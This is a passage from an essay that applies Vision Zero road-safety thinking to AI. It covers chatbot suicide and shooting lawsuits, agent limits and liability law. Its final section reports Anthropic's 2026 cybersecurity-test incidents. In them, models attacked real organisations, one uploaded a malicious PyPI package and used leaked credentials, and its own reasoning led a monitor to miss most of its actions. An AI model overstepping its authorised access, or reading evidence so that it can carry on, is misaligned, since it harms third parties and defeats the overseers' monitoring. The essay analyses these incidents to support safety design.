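| 317 | 107 | −103 |

Only the first row is Elvik's, but the other two follow from his figures. At the top of his range, the programme saves about 100 lives a year. He concludes only that we cannot rule out that a massive effort would be counterproductive. Elvebakk overstates this when she writes that Elvik "has shown" that preventing all serious traffic accidents would probably raise mortality elsewhere.

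The third premise is the weakest. Elvik thinks the link between income and mortality is probably causal, but concedes that no study fully meets the usual criteria for causality. Money spent on crash barriers is also income for the people who make and install them. A simpler version of the argument, which avoids these problems, is that a government with a fixed budget can't spend the same money on both barriers and hospitals. The only good reply is to fund the measures that give the most safety for the money first, and keep checking what else the money could do.

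Norwegian road deaths fell about as much between 2000 and 2019 as in the hypothetical programme, and life expectancy rose over the same years. This suggests that a reduction of this size need not raise overall mortality, as Elvik feared it would. It doesn't refute him, because the real decline was gradual and may have come from cheaper measures.

His later work also narrows the disagreement. In *How would setting policy priorities according to cost-benefit analyses affect the provision*, Elvik found that measures whose benefits exceed their costs could prevent 50–60% of road deaths in Norway and Sweden if both countries pursued them consistently for ten years. An economist and a supporter of Vision Zero can therefore recommend the same measures for much of the way to zero. In *How to trade safety against cost, time and other impacts* (2019), Elvik argues that researchers have found no credible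 monetary value for life and limb, so cost-benefit analysis can't establish the right balance between safety and other impacts. He suggests describing a policy's effects as changes in how long people live and in what health. A road authority could assess policies this way without giving up its zero target.

### A legal zero: the Delaney Clause

In 1958 the US Congress barred approval of any food additive that causes cancer in humans or animals, and similar clauses cover colourings and drugs given to farm animals. The Delaney clauses, named after James Delaney, the congressman who championed the idea, amount to a cancer risk limit of zero, enforced by a zero-tolerance rule. Once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds that an additive causes cancer in an animal, it must refuse or revoke approval, however small the risk to people.

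There was a case for a flat ban. For many carcinogens, scientists know of no risk-free dose, and experts can badly misjudge what level is safe. After the discovery in 1974 that vinyl chloride causes cancer, the workplace exposure limit fell from 500 parts per million to 1. A ban also spares regulators from arguing with manufacturers over every risk estimate.

In 1958 chemists could detect amounts down to around 50 parts per million. Within about two decades they could detect parts per trillion, amounts tens of millions of times smaller. Michigan State University's Center for Research on Ingredient Safety considers it nearly certain that the lawmakers of 1958 did not have such sensitivity in mind. Inspectors could now find traces in food that would once have passed as clean, so the law became stricter in practice without anyone amending it.

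The rule for farm animals allowed a carcinogenic drug if no residue would be found in the meat. The Cato Institute, in *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*, objected that every detection method has a limit, so no test can prove that there is no residue. The Department of Justice, in *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection*, later advised that once the FDA had approved a method, it did not have to switch to the best one available. The opinion also refers to residues at or above the "no residue" level, so "no residue" had come to mean less than a certain amount.

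Regulators also tried to exempt trivial risks. The FDA had approved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, because it estimated that their cancer risk was negligible. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled, "with some reluctance", that the clause had no exception for such risks. The American Council on Science and Health argues for repeal in *Modernize the Food Safety Laws*, citing a colouring whose added cancer risk was one in 19 billion, or less than one case in the entire world.

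The law had its strangest results with pesticides. If processing concentrated a residue above the level allowed on the raw crop, the law treated it as a food additive. Meadows describes a carcinogenic pesticide that is legal at 7 parts per million in an apple but illegal at 8 in applesauce. Mintzer and Osteen (1997), in *New Uniform Standards for Pesticide Residues in Food*, explain that the standard for raw crops also took account of the need for an adequate and economical food supply, while the standard for processed food allowed no cancer risk. In 1992 another appeals court refused to exempt four pesticides with small risks (LexPlug, *Les v. Reilly*).

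Congress exempted pesticides from the Delaney Clause in 1996. Resources' *Resolving the Delaney Paradox* calls this a partial solution, and *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated* stresses that the ban on carcinogenic additives stayed in force. Under that ban, FDA (2025) revoked approval of the colouring Red No. 3 in food "as a matter of law", because high doses cause cancer in male rats through a hormonal mechanism that does not occur in humans. The IACM, a trade association for colour manufacturers, quotes the agency's finding that the dye otherwise meets the safety standard. According to the National Agricultural Law Center's *FDA Bans Red Dye No. 3*, food manufacturers have until 15 January 2027 to comply.

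Congress thus gave up the legal zero where it interfered with growing food, but kept it for colourings, which people can do without. A legal zero is tolerable when the banned thing does little good. The clause also shows the danger of tying a ban to whatever tests can detect. If regulators banned every medical chatbot that had ever given a dangerous answer in testing, they would eventually have to ban them all as testing improved, even those that had become safer.

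### When withholding a system also does harm

Unlike a red dye, a medical chatbot might improve people's health. Suppose that 100,000 people a year have symptoms that could be urgent, and that without the chatbot 500 of them come to serious harm because they wait too long. The chatbot gets 300 of those 500 to hospital in time. It also falsely reassures 50 other people, who come to serious harm but would otherwise have gone to hospital and been fine. The chatbot therefore reduces the number seriously harmed from 500 to 250.

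A risk limit of zero keeps the chatbot off the market, and all 500 come to harm. A zero-tolerance rule that shuts it down after one dangerous answer has nearly the same result. Under a zero target, the hospital group can launch the chatbot but must keep working on the 50. Waiting three months for a better version would spare 12 or 13 people a false reassurance but leave 75 without a timely warning. Regulators of driverless cars face the same kind of choice.

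This calculation depends on numbers that are hard to get. Nobody can identify the 300 people who would have waited too long, and the developer benefits from a high estimate. The alternative to the chatbot may be a nurse on the telephone, who might do better. Where a single failure could kill a great many people, a modest yearly benefit can't justify much risk, so a limit very close to zero makes more sense.

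Even with perfect numbers, a net saving of lives doesn't show that the harm is acceptable. Elvik shows why with the "survival lottery", a thought experiment in which doctors kill people chosen at random and use their organs to save a larger number. Anyone who only wanted to minimise deaths would have to support it while organs are scarce. Launching a chatbot is far from killing people for their organs, but here too the 50 people injured are not the same people as the 300, and they would have been better off without it. Setting the goal first and compromising afterwards suits this case well, because the hospital group can accept the chatbot for now without treating those 50 injuries as acceptable.

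It also matters whose failures the target covers. If the goal is that the chatbot causes no harm, the hospital group can meet it immediately by making the chatbot refuse every medical question, and the target won't count the 500 people who will come to harm. Tingvall and Haworth acknowledge a similar loophole on the roads, where an authority can always cut deaths by reducing mobility. But drivers notice a closed road, while a patient who never got a warning may not know the chatbot could have given one.

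Vision Zero counts everyone who dies in a traffic accident, whether or not the road authority caused it. The equivalent goal for the hospital group would be that no patient comes to serious harm through delayed care. Under that goal, the chatbot's refusal to answer would no longer look like success. A hospital group could reasonably adopt the goal for its own patients, but the chatbot's developer could not take it on alone, because the developer controls only one of the many reasons people wait too long.

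## Who is responsible for the safety of a deployed AI system?

A patient who uses a hospital group's chatbot depends on the developer that trained the model, the hospital group that deployed it and the regulator that allowed it. Under Sweden's three rules, all three would count as designers of the system and share ultimate responsibility for its safety. If users didn't follow instructions, the designers would have to take further steps to prevent harm.

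### Dividing the work between designers

Suppose a company sells teenagers a homework app built on another firm's language model, and some of them start using it late at night to talk about wanting to die. The people who could do something about this control different things:

| Who | What they control | What they could change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Training, built-in safeguards, who may buy access | Retrain the model, or cut off a careless deployer |
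| Deployer | Age checks, instructions to the model, length of sessions | Hand such conversations to a trained person |
| Regulator | Rules for every competitor | Require the same fix from all of them |
| User | What they type, and whether they keep to the terms of use | Their own behaviour, if they are able to |

The first rule makes all the designers responsible but doesn't specify who should act first, so each can wait for another. The developer can point to a contract that required the deployer to protect children, and the deployer can reply that it didn't train the model. A sensible approach would be to divide the work by what each knows and can change. The deployer knows that its users are teenagers and the developer is more likely to know that the model's safeguards weaken in long conversations, so each needs to tell the other. If the deployer can't solve the problem with the controls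 it has, the developer has to. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download can't take the copies back, so it has to do more of this work before release.

A chatbot's terms of use contain most of the rules its users have to follow. The third rule applies when users break those terms, whether because they never read them, don't accept them or are unable to follow them.

### Blame and repair

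Responsibility for a death can mean fault for that death or a duty to prevent future ones. Fahlquist (2006), in *Responsibility ascriptions and Vision Zero*, calls these backward-looking and forward-looking responsibility, and notes that the backward-looking kind implies blame.

Vision Zero gives designers forward-looking responsibility because blaming someone often leaves the danger in place. If a drunk driver hits a tree and his passenger dies, a court can convict the driver, but the tree will still be a metre from the road. The road authority can be responsible for removing the tree without having done anything wrong, and that responsibility doesn't reduce the driver's guilt.

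Deciding that a company should change its chatbot also requires less proof than winning damages for a suicide. To win damages, a family generally has to show that the chatbot helped cause the death, and nobody can find out what the person would have done without the chatbot. Vision Zero's third rule also applies when there is only a risk of injury, so dangerous conversations are enough reason to change the chatbot.

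Blame and repair still affect each other. A designer that knows about a hazard and ignores it for years deserves blame, but fear of blame can also delay a repair, as it nearly did with the concrete foundation outside Stockholm. To reduce this fear, U.S. federal courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective. California's state courts allow such evidence in strict product liability cases, and strict liability is one of the main claims against OpenAI there.

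### Sweden's attempt to make designers legally responsible

When the Swedish parliament adopted the three rules in 1997, it left the existing traffic law in place. In *Vision Zero. How a Policy Innovation is Dashed by Interest Conflicts*, Belin and Tillgren used official documents to trace what happened between then and 2009, and they call the legal result "meager". Belin worked on road safety for the government, so he isn't a detached observer, but the verdict is unflattering to the government.

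An inquiry reported in 2000 that the law placed practically no duty on system designers to prevent traffic injuries, whereas safety duties were much more developed in other kinds of transport and in workplaces. It proposed a law covering all system designers. According to Belin's *At national level*, the inquiry also wanted designers to study fatal accidents and propose improvements, and an inspectorate to check that these investigations were adequate. The government never introduced the law. In 2003 it created an inspectorate, but inside the Road Administration and without a formal legal basis. The inspectorate criticised its parent agency for lacking a safety culture, and closed when a new transport agency opened in 2009.

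Later inquiries proposed less. One reported that binding every designer at once was impossible and suggested starting with the state's roads. Another, in 2008, proposed including municipal streets. Neither proposal became law. An EU directive on road safety management, which Sweden had opposed, finally produced a legal duty. The resulting act requires the state road authority to "systematically and continuously" take the measures needed to prevent serious injuries, but only on the trans-European network, which makes up about 20% of the national road network and carries 62% of the traffic. Most of those who commented on the act's scope wanted it to cover more roads. The government refused because the costs were uncertain and it wanted to reduce regulation. The Road Administration, the country's largest road manager, had itself argued that the cost estimates were too vague.

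Belin and Tillgren offer four explanations. The first is that the reform was complex, because "system designer" covers nearly everyone except the individual road user. The second is conflict of interest. They draw on the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who argued that laws are hard to pass when the benefits are spread over many people and the burdens fall on a few, because the few organise. By narrowing the proposals to road managers, the inquiries made the law clearer but concentrated its burden on a group well placed to resist. The third is that the government was influencing designers in other ways, including crash-test ratings for cars and growing spending on safer roads, which weakened the case for a law. The fourth is the influence of the EU. Belin and Tillgren hesitate to call the episode a failure, since the idea of designer responsibility had become established and the other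 measures may have worked.

Those other measures worked partly because the state owned the main roads and could pay to rebuild them. No government can rebuild a private company's chatbot in the same way, so legal duties probably matter more for AI than they did for Swedish roads. They may also be harder to pass, because the costs would fall on a few rich companies that would have strong reasons to resist. The Swedish inquiries suggest starting with a clearly defined group, such as the developers of the most widely used chatbots, but this would also concentrate the opposition.

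Wilson thought a scandal could break such a deadlock. Sweden had one in 1998, when the head of a road safety charity accused the Road Administration of causing two men's deaths and a newspaper took up the cause. The government set up the first inquiry in response. It also announced a review of the charity's use of public money. The deaths of several teenagers have brought similar attention to chatbots, and the teenagers' families have gone to court without waiting for new laws.

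### Chatbots and suicide

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), they allege that ChatGPT made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

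OpenAI replied in November 2025 that Adam had broken its terms of use. The terms barred anyone under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred all users from bypassing its safeguards or using it for self-harm. The company also said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used it.

These points may reduce OpenAI's share of the blame, but under the third rule they are reasons for the company to do more. If minors use the service without consent, the company needs a better way to identify minors. If a boy in despair can get round a safeguard, it is too weak for the people who most need it. If a chatbot has recommended help 100 times and the conversation carries on as before, recommending it again is unlikely to be enough.

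On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post acknowledging that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls the following month. The third rule would have required the company to act as soon as it recognised the risk, whether or not anyone had died. OpenAI would have had to test the safeguards on conversations as long as Adam's and find a way to bring in a person when a user seemed to be in danger. It would not have had to stop all talk of suicide, and cutting off a desperate user might leave them more alone.

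A later case suggests that problems remained. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports his family's allegation that ChatGPT helped him, at his request, schedule social media posts to appear after his death. No court has tested this claim, but if it's true, a designer should treat the failure as urgent whoever wins the case.

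The best-known lawsuits against Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, ended without a trial. Megan Garcia sued the company in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle her case and others brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The companies did not disclose the terms.

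A settlement can compensate a family, but it produces no public finding about what went wrong, so other designers learn little from it. The change that mattered for other children came before the settlement, in November 2025, when Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The third rule requires this kind of step, though this one came 21 months after Sewell's death.

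### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at her former school before killing herself. About two dozen other people survived with injuries.

In June 2025, before the shooting, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to one lawsuit described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. She opened another and kept using ChatGPT, and the company says it discovered the second account only after the shooting. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

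The plaintiffs and OpenAI dispute who decided against calling the police. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat to real people and recommended contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the public relations team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies that Lehane was involved or that public relations played any part.

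The courts may have to decide who is to blame, but the third rule applies whoever made the decision. After the first account was flagged, OpenAI knew that a user had broken its rules on violence. It imposed a penalty, which she evaded by opening another account. In April 2026 the company said it had a "zero tolerance" policy on using its tools to assist violence. The case shows that such a policy may achieve little on its own, because banning a user punishes the breach without making her any less dangerous.

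Under the third rule, OpenAI would have needed a better way to recognise banned users who came back. It would also have needed a procedure for reporting serious threats, with a threshold set in advance and the decision left to people trained to assess threats. OpenAI says it notifies the police of an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", but "imminent" may be a poor test if someone attacks eight months later. Nobody knows whether calling the police in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting, since they might have found nothing they could act on.

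OpenAI wants Canadian courts to hear the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the company's argument that the shooting raises questions about local police, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. Pointing to these other factors helps a defendant in a dispute over blame, but under Vision Zero OpenAI still has something to fix, and those responsible for these areas may too.

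They can hardly do so without knowing what happened. British Columbia's attorney general said in September that OpenAI had refused to give the province the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The company later asked the court to keep the records sealed. A California judge ordered their release in early December (The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*), almost ten months after the shooting. Crash investigators, by contrast, can usually examine the road on the day of the crash.

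The province has also sued. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. The order would be closer to what the third rule requires than the damages, which would pay for harm already done.

### The law in December 2026

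American courts are mostly applying laws older than chatbots. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 cases at the end of January, including the Raines'. By December there were 33. OpenAI's liability depends largely on whether ChatGPT is a product or, as the company argues, a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable without being careless, while people suing over a service generally have to prove carelessness. If ChatGPT is a product, OpenAI's terms of use are unlikely to be a complete defence, because California's product law covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, such as unhappy teenagers ignoring those terms.

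When a user harms someone else, the company's knowledge becomes more important. In a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It is harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have known in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because it had flagged the account. In those cases, OpenAI also claims that "conversations with AI" deserve the same constitutional protection as books and video games, as McIntyre (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*. But a book's publisher does not usually know what a particular reader is planning.

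Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October, following a suit by Florida in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Their main charge is that OpenAI falsely presented its products as safe. Such a suit can succeed without settling whether ChatGPT caused any particular death.

Some recent state laws come closer to the third rule. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbot operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer at-risk users to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue. New York has a similar requirement. Another California law prevents developers and deployers from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. No federal law seems to settle who is liable when a chatbot contributes to a death, though senators proposed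 in 2025 to treat AI systems as products.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes companies liable for harm caused by defective software, including AI systems. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. If a deployer builds a defective model into its own product, the developer and the deployer can both be liable. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can sometimes presume that a product was defective or caused the harm if the technology makes this too difficult to prove.

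Two of the directive's provisions resemble the third rule. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, and the preamble mentions the foreseeable behaviour of children. A manufacturer that still controls a product can also be liable for failing to provide a necessary safety update. However, a court may reduce the damages if the injured person was partly at fault. The directive also provides for compensation after an injury but does not require anyone to prevent further injuries.

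### The case for user responsibility

There are good reasons to leave users with more responsibility than the third rule suggests. Raine and Tumbler Ridge both involved intentional harm, whereas Vision Zero's goal covers accidents. Sweden excludes suicides from its road death statistics, and deliberately running somebody over isn't a traffic accident. Extending the third rule to intentional harm therefore needs a separate argument.

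Norway's version of Vision Zero doesn't clearly cover deliberate rule-breaking. Nævestad and colleagues suggest this may be because the country has so many quiet rural roads that it can't realistically make them all safe for people who break the rules. Chatbot developers have a harder problem, since a determined user can keep rewording a request or switch to a model with fewer safeguards.

The argument for extending the rule is stronger for suicide than for murder. Many suicidal crises pass, which is why barriers on bridges can save lives, and a chatbot that makes self-harm harder might do the same. But somebody planning a murder may look for help elsewhere. A company should still refuse to help and should act on serious threats it knows about, but it can't be responsible for preventing every crime its users might commit.

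Users' autonomy matters too. An adult who is grieving or writing a crime novel may want to discuss death without getting a helpline number in every reply. If companies were held responsible for everything users did after a conversation, they would have a strong incentive to refuse such conversations.

Preventing harm can also require surveillance. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users brought a proposed class action against OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that outside reviewers read millions of private conversations without users' consent. OpenAI also faces lawsuits that accuse it of doing too little about what it found in private conversations.

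Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else will flag 90 attackers and about 100,000 harmless people. If human reviewers clear 99% of the harmless people and miss none of the attackers, the police will receive about 1,000 false reports along with 90 correct ones. A false report could bring armed officers to the home of a teenager who was writing a story. People in despair might also stop confiding in a chatbot that could report them.

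These drawbacks are a reason to choose repairs carefully. A company can make its safeguards more reliable in long conversations without having employees read users' private messages, so it has little excuse not to. Reporting users to the police intrudes much more on innocent people, so the threshold for it should be higher, and the company shouldn't set it alone. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, complained to Bond that the only people looking at safety systems are those who make money from them. Lawmakers are system designers too, so setting a public threshold for such reports is part of their job.

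## Can AI be designed so that its mistakes do no serious harm?

Vision Zero accepts crashes that are too mild to cause lasting harm. Some AI systems allow a similar approach. For example, a shop can let an AI agent (a system that takes actions, such as making payments, as well as producing text) handle refunds, but cap how much it pays out. It is much harder to decide what to limit when a lonely teenager talks to a chatbot every night.

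### Working back from a survivable crash

In *Automated Vehicles*, Lie, Tingvall and colleagues (2022) treat a crash as the end of a chain of events that designers can interrupt at several points. They call this the integrated safety chain.

| What is happening | What can still prevent serious injury |
| --- | --- |
| Normal driving | Speeds at which any likely crash is survivable |
| The car drifts or gets too close to another | Warnings and stability control, which help the driver recover |
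| The driver probably can't recover in time | Automatic emergency braking |
| A crash is unavoidable | Further braking, which makes the impact gentler |
| The crash | Seat belts, airbags and the body of the car |
| Afterwards | Rescue, medical care and rehabilitation |

Designers can find a safe speed by working backwards from what the human body can withstand. Volvo Cars and Trafikverket did this in 2011 for roads without a central barrier. They assumed that people in the best cars would escape life-threatening injury if a crash changed their speed by 60 km/h, and that the car could slow by 20 km/h before impact. Such a road can therefore allow 60 + 20 = 80 km/h. Where cars might hit pedestrians, the same calculation gave 30 + 10 = 40 km/h. Cars with weaker bodies or no automatic braking have a lower safe speed.

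These calculations depend heavily on automatic braking. Slowing from 80 to 60 km/h removes 44% of the car's kinetic energy. If the automatic braking fails and the driver doesn't react, the car hits at 80 km/h, with 78% more energy than the calculation allowed for. Lie and colleagues recommend that automated vehicles have safety systems separate from the systems that do the driving, so that one fault is less likely to disable both. They conclude that roads, which Vision Zero adapted to human failure, must also be "adapted for the failing machines".

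### What would take the place of speed?

To copy this method, an AI designer needs to limit something that makes mistakes more harmful as it increases. Access is an obvious candidate. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, advises companies to restrict which tools and systems an agent can use. An agent that can read a customer database but not write to it can't corrupt the records, although it might still leak them.

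Where an agent controls machinery, designers can limit physical energy. Anthropic is testing a common standard for connecting agents to laboratory and factory equipment, in which each device's software gives the agent the safety limits that will apply. These limits need to work even when the agent misunderstands what it is doing. In early trials, researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech had to guide Anthropic's model, Claude, to recognise that foam in protein samples, not software bugs, was causing errors.

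Money is easy to ration, but network access isn't, because a single open connection can lead to the whole internet.

The harm from a mistake also depends on how quickly and how often it is repeated. A person who misreads a price list might make ten bad orders in a morning, while an agent might make ten thousand. IMDA warns that agents can act too quickly for anyone to stop an unauthorised action in time, and that people who have to approve everything stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they hadn't simply stopped watching. But interrupting an agent prevents serious harm only if the damage happens slowly or someone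 can undo it.

Irreversibility is therefore another candidate. IMDA describes how Dayos, a business software company, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically check the agent's work. The company's AI agent handles about 60% of requests alone, including password resets. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as changes to security settings. Dayos seems optimistic in treating password resets as fully reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, the company can lock the impostor out but can't recover any data the impostor has already copied.

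Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agent actions in a sample of nearly a million were irreversible, or about 8,000 actions. The estimate relies on Claude's own classification of one company's traffic. It counts an email to a customer as irreversible, so an irreversible action isn't necessarily serious.

Finally, the same mistake does more damage to some people than to others, just as the same car does more damage to a pedestrian than to another driver. Dobbe discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly on the basis of an automated risk classification. Many families fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or cars, and some people killed themselves. An equally inaccurate system for choosing which companies to send a tax leaflet would have done almost no harm.

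No single one of these candidates can replace speed. An agent that rapidly sends irreversible emails may be only a nuisance, while a slow agent that decides one poor family's benefits can ruin that family. Designers will usually have to limit a combination of them that depends on the job.

### A refund agent with a limit and a delay

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, made a tool for setting such limits generally available in March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the tool works outside the agent's code and intercepts each of the agent's requests to check it against the company's rules, so an agent that misunderstands its instructions still can't exceed the limits.

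AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a refund tool that only a user called John may use, for refunds of "$500 or less". The system refuses anything that no rule permits. The code in the example permits only amounts below $500, so John couldn't refund exactly $500. This mistake is harmless, but it shows that software enforces a rule as written, even when the writer meant something else.

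A cap on each refund doesn't limit how many refunds the agent makes. InfoQ (2026) points out that Cedar, the language these rules are written in, evaluates each request separately, so a thousand refunds of $499 would all pass. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes newer rules that can limit how often an agent acts within a period or keep a running total below a threshold. These rules cover a single session, so a shop that runs many sessions at once also needs a limit on the account that pays the refunds.

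Suppose a shop's agent can make 40 refunds an hour of up to $500 each, and a fault causes it to approve every claim. Staff take up to six hours to notice. If the shop waits a while before paying each refund, staff can cancel the ones still pending when they discover the fault. The most the shop can lose is

L = m · r · (t − d)

where *m* is the largest refund, *r* is the number of refunds an hour, *t* is the number of hours until staff notice and *d* is the delay before payment. If the delay is longer than *t*, the shop loses nothing. With no delay, it could lose 500 × 40 × 6 = $120,000. With a four-hour delay, it could lose $40,000.

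As with the safe speed on a road, the shop can work backwards from the loss it can afford to the number of refunds it can allow each hour. If it can afford to lose $25,000 and the delay is four hours, the agent can make 25,000 / (500 × 2) = 25 refunds an hour. A five-hour delay would allow 50 an hour, just as better brakes allow a higher speed.

The problem is that *t* can be long. If the fault appears on a Friday evening and nobody looks for 60 hours, an agent making 25 refunds an hour with a four-hour delay could pay out $700,000. The shop should therefore also stop all payments once they reach $25,000, until a person has checked them. This limit works even if nobody has noticed a problem.

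All these limits protect the shop from paying too much, but they do nothing for a customer whose valid claim the agent rejects. Someone who needs that $500 for rent could be in serious trouble while the shop's figures look fine. The shop could send every refusal to a member of staff, but that would cost more and make honest customers wait longer for their money.

### Why reliability is not enough

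The refund agent could be wrong fairly often without doing much damage. Dobbe takes a general version of this point from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety: "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." Roundabouts show why it isn't necessary, since drivers still make mistakes there but seldom die of them.

*Unsafe at any AUC* describes a case in which reliability wasn't enough. An American healthcare model helped decide which patients should get extra care, using the cost of their treatment as a measure of how ill they were. Much less was spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. Its developers had been concerned about bias but didn't see that their choice of measure was causing it. Predicting costs more accurately would not have solved the problem, because costs didn't reflect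 how ill patients were.

Leveson proposes starting instead with hazards, which are states of a system that lead to an accident if surrounding conditions are bad enough. Designers then set constraints that keep the system out of those states. In the Dutch case, a suitable constraint might be that no family has to repay benefits until an official has examined the evidence and the family has had a chance to answer it. A wrong classification alone could then no longer cause anyone to lose their home. If designers can't make a model reliable, Dobbe suggests using it only where its errors can't create a hazard.

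*Unsafe at any AUC* argues that designing a hazard out is better than having to control it. It also criticises multiplying the small failure probabilities of separate components and then ignoring the result. Two safeguards that each fail once in 100 attempts will fail together once in 10,000 only if they fail for unrelated reasons. If the same thing defeats both, they may fail together once in 100.

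### Anthropic's 2026 cybersecurity incidents

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can break into computers. In these tests, the model has to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that models had broken into three real organisations during such tests. The company found a fourth incident in August.

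An outside partner had built all the tests involved. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack. Anthropic had switched off the usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is normal in such tests.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, realised its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

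In a July report, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models. It changed its mind in September, concluding in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on. Mythos 5 had repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, but when researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the internet was real, it behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

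The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* puts more weight on the tests, and calls the incidents a supply-chain problem rather than four independent model failures. Vision Zero gives this view some support. Telling a model that it has no internet access, instead of cutting the connection, is like putting up a road sign instead of a barrier. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

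However, designers can't always build that barrier, because many useful agents need the internet to do their jobs. How the model behaves once it is connected therefore matters as well. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

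The September assessment also contains an example of safeguards that don't fail independently. Anthropic tested whether an automated monitor, which reads records of what models do, would have noticed the PyPI attack. Mythos 5 had attacked because it mistook the environment for a simulation, and its written reasoning led the monitor to make the same mistake, so the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. Lie and colleagues hoped to avoid this kind of shared failure by separating a car's safety systems from its driving systems.

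Better models help, but not enough to do without barriers. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates in ordinary use are probably far lower, but a drop from 82% to 33% is still not enough to justify leaving a live connection open. Anthropic produced these findings about its own models, and it has arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate the incidents.

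### Harms with no survivable speed

Road designers could set speeds because they had a curve relating speed to injury risk. Nobody has a similar curve for persuasion or emotional dependence. A company can easily measure how long people talk to its chatbot, but an hour a day may comfort one user and isolate another. A single message may seriously harm someone in crisis. The content of the messages and the user's state probably matter more than the amount of use.

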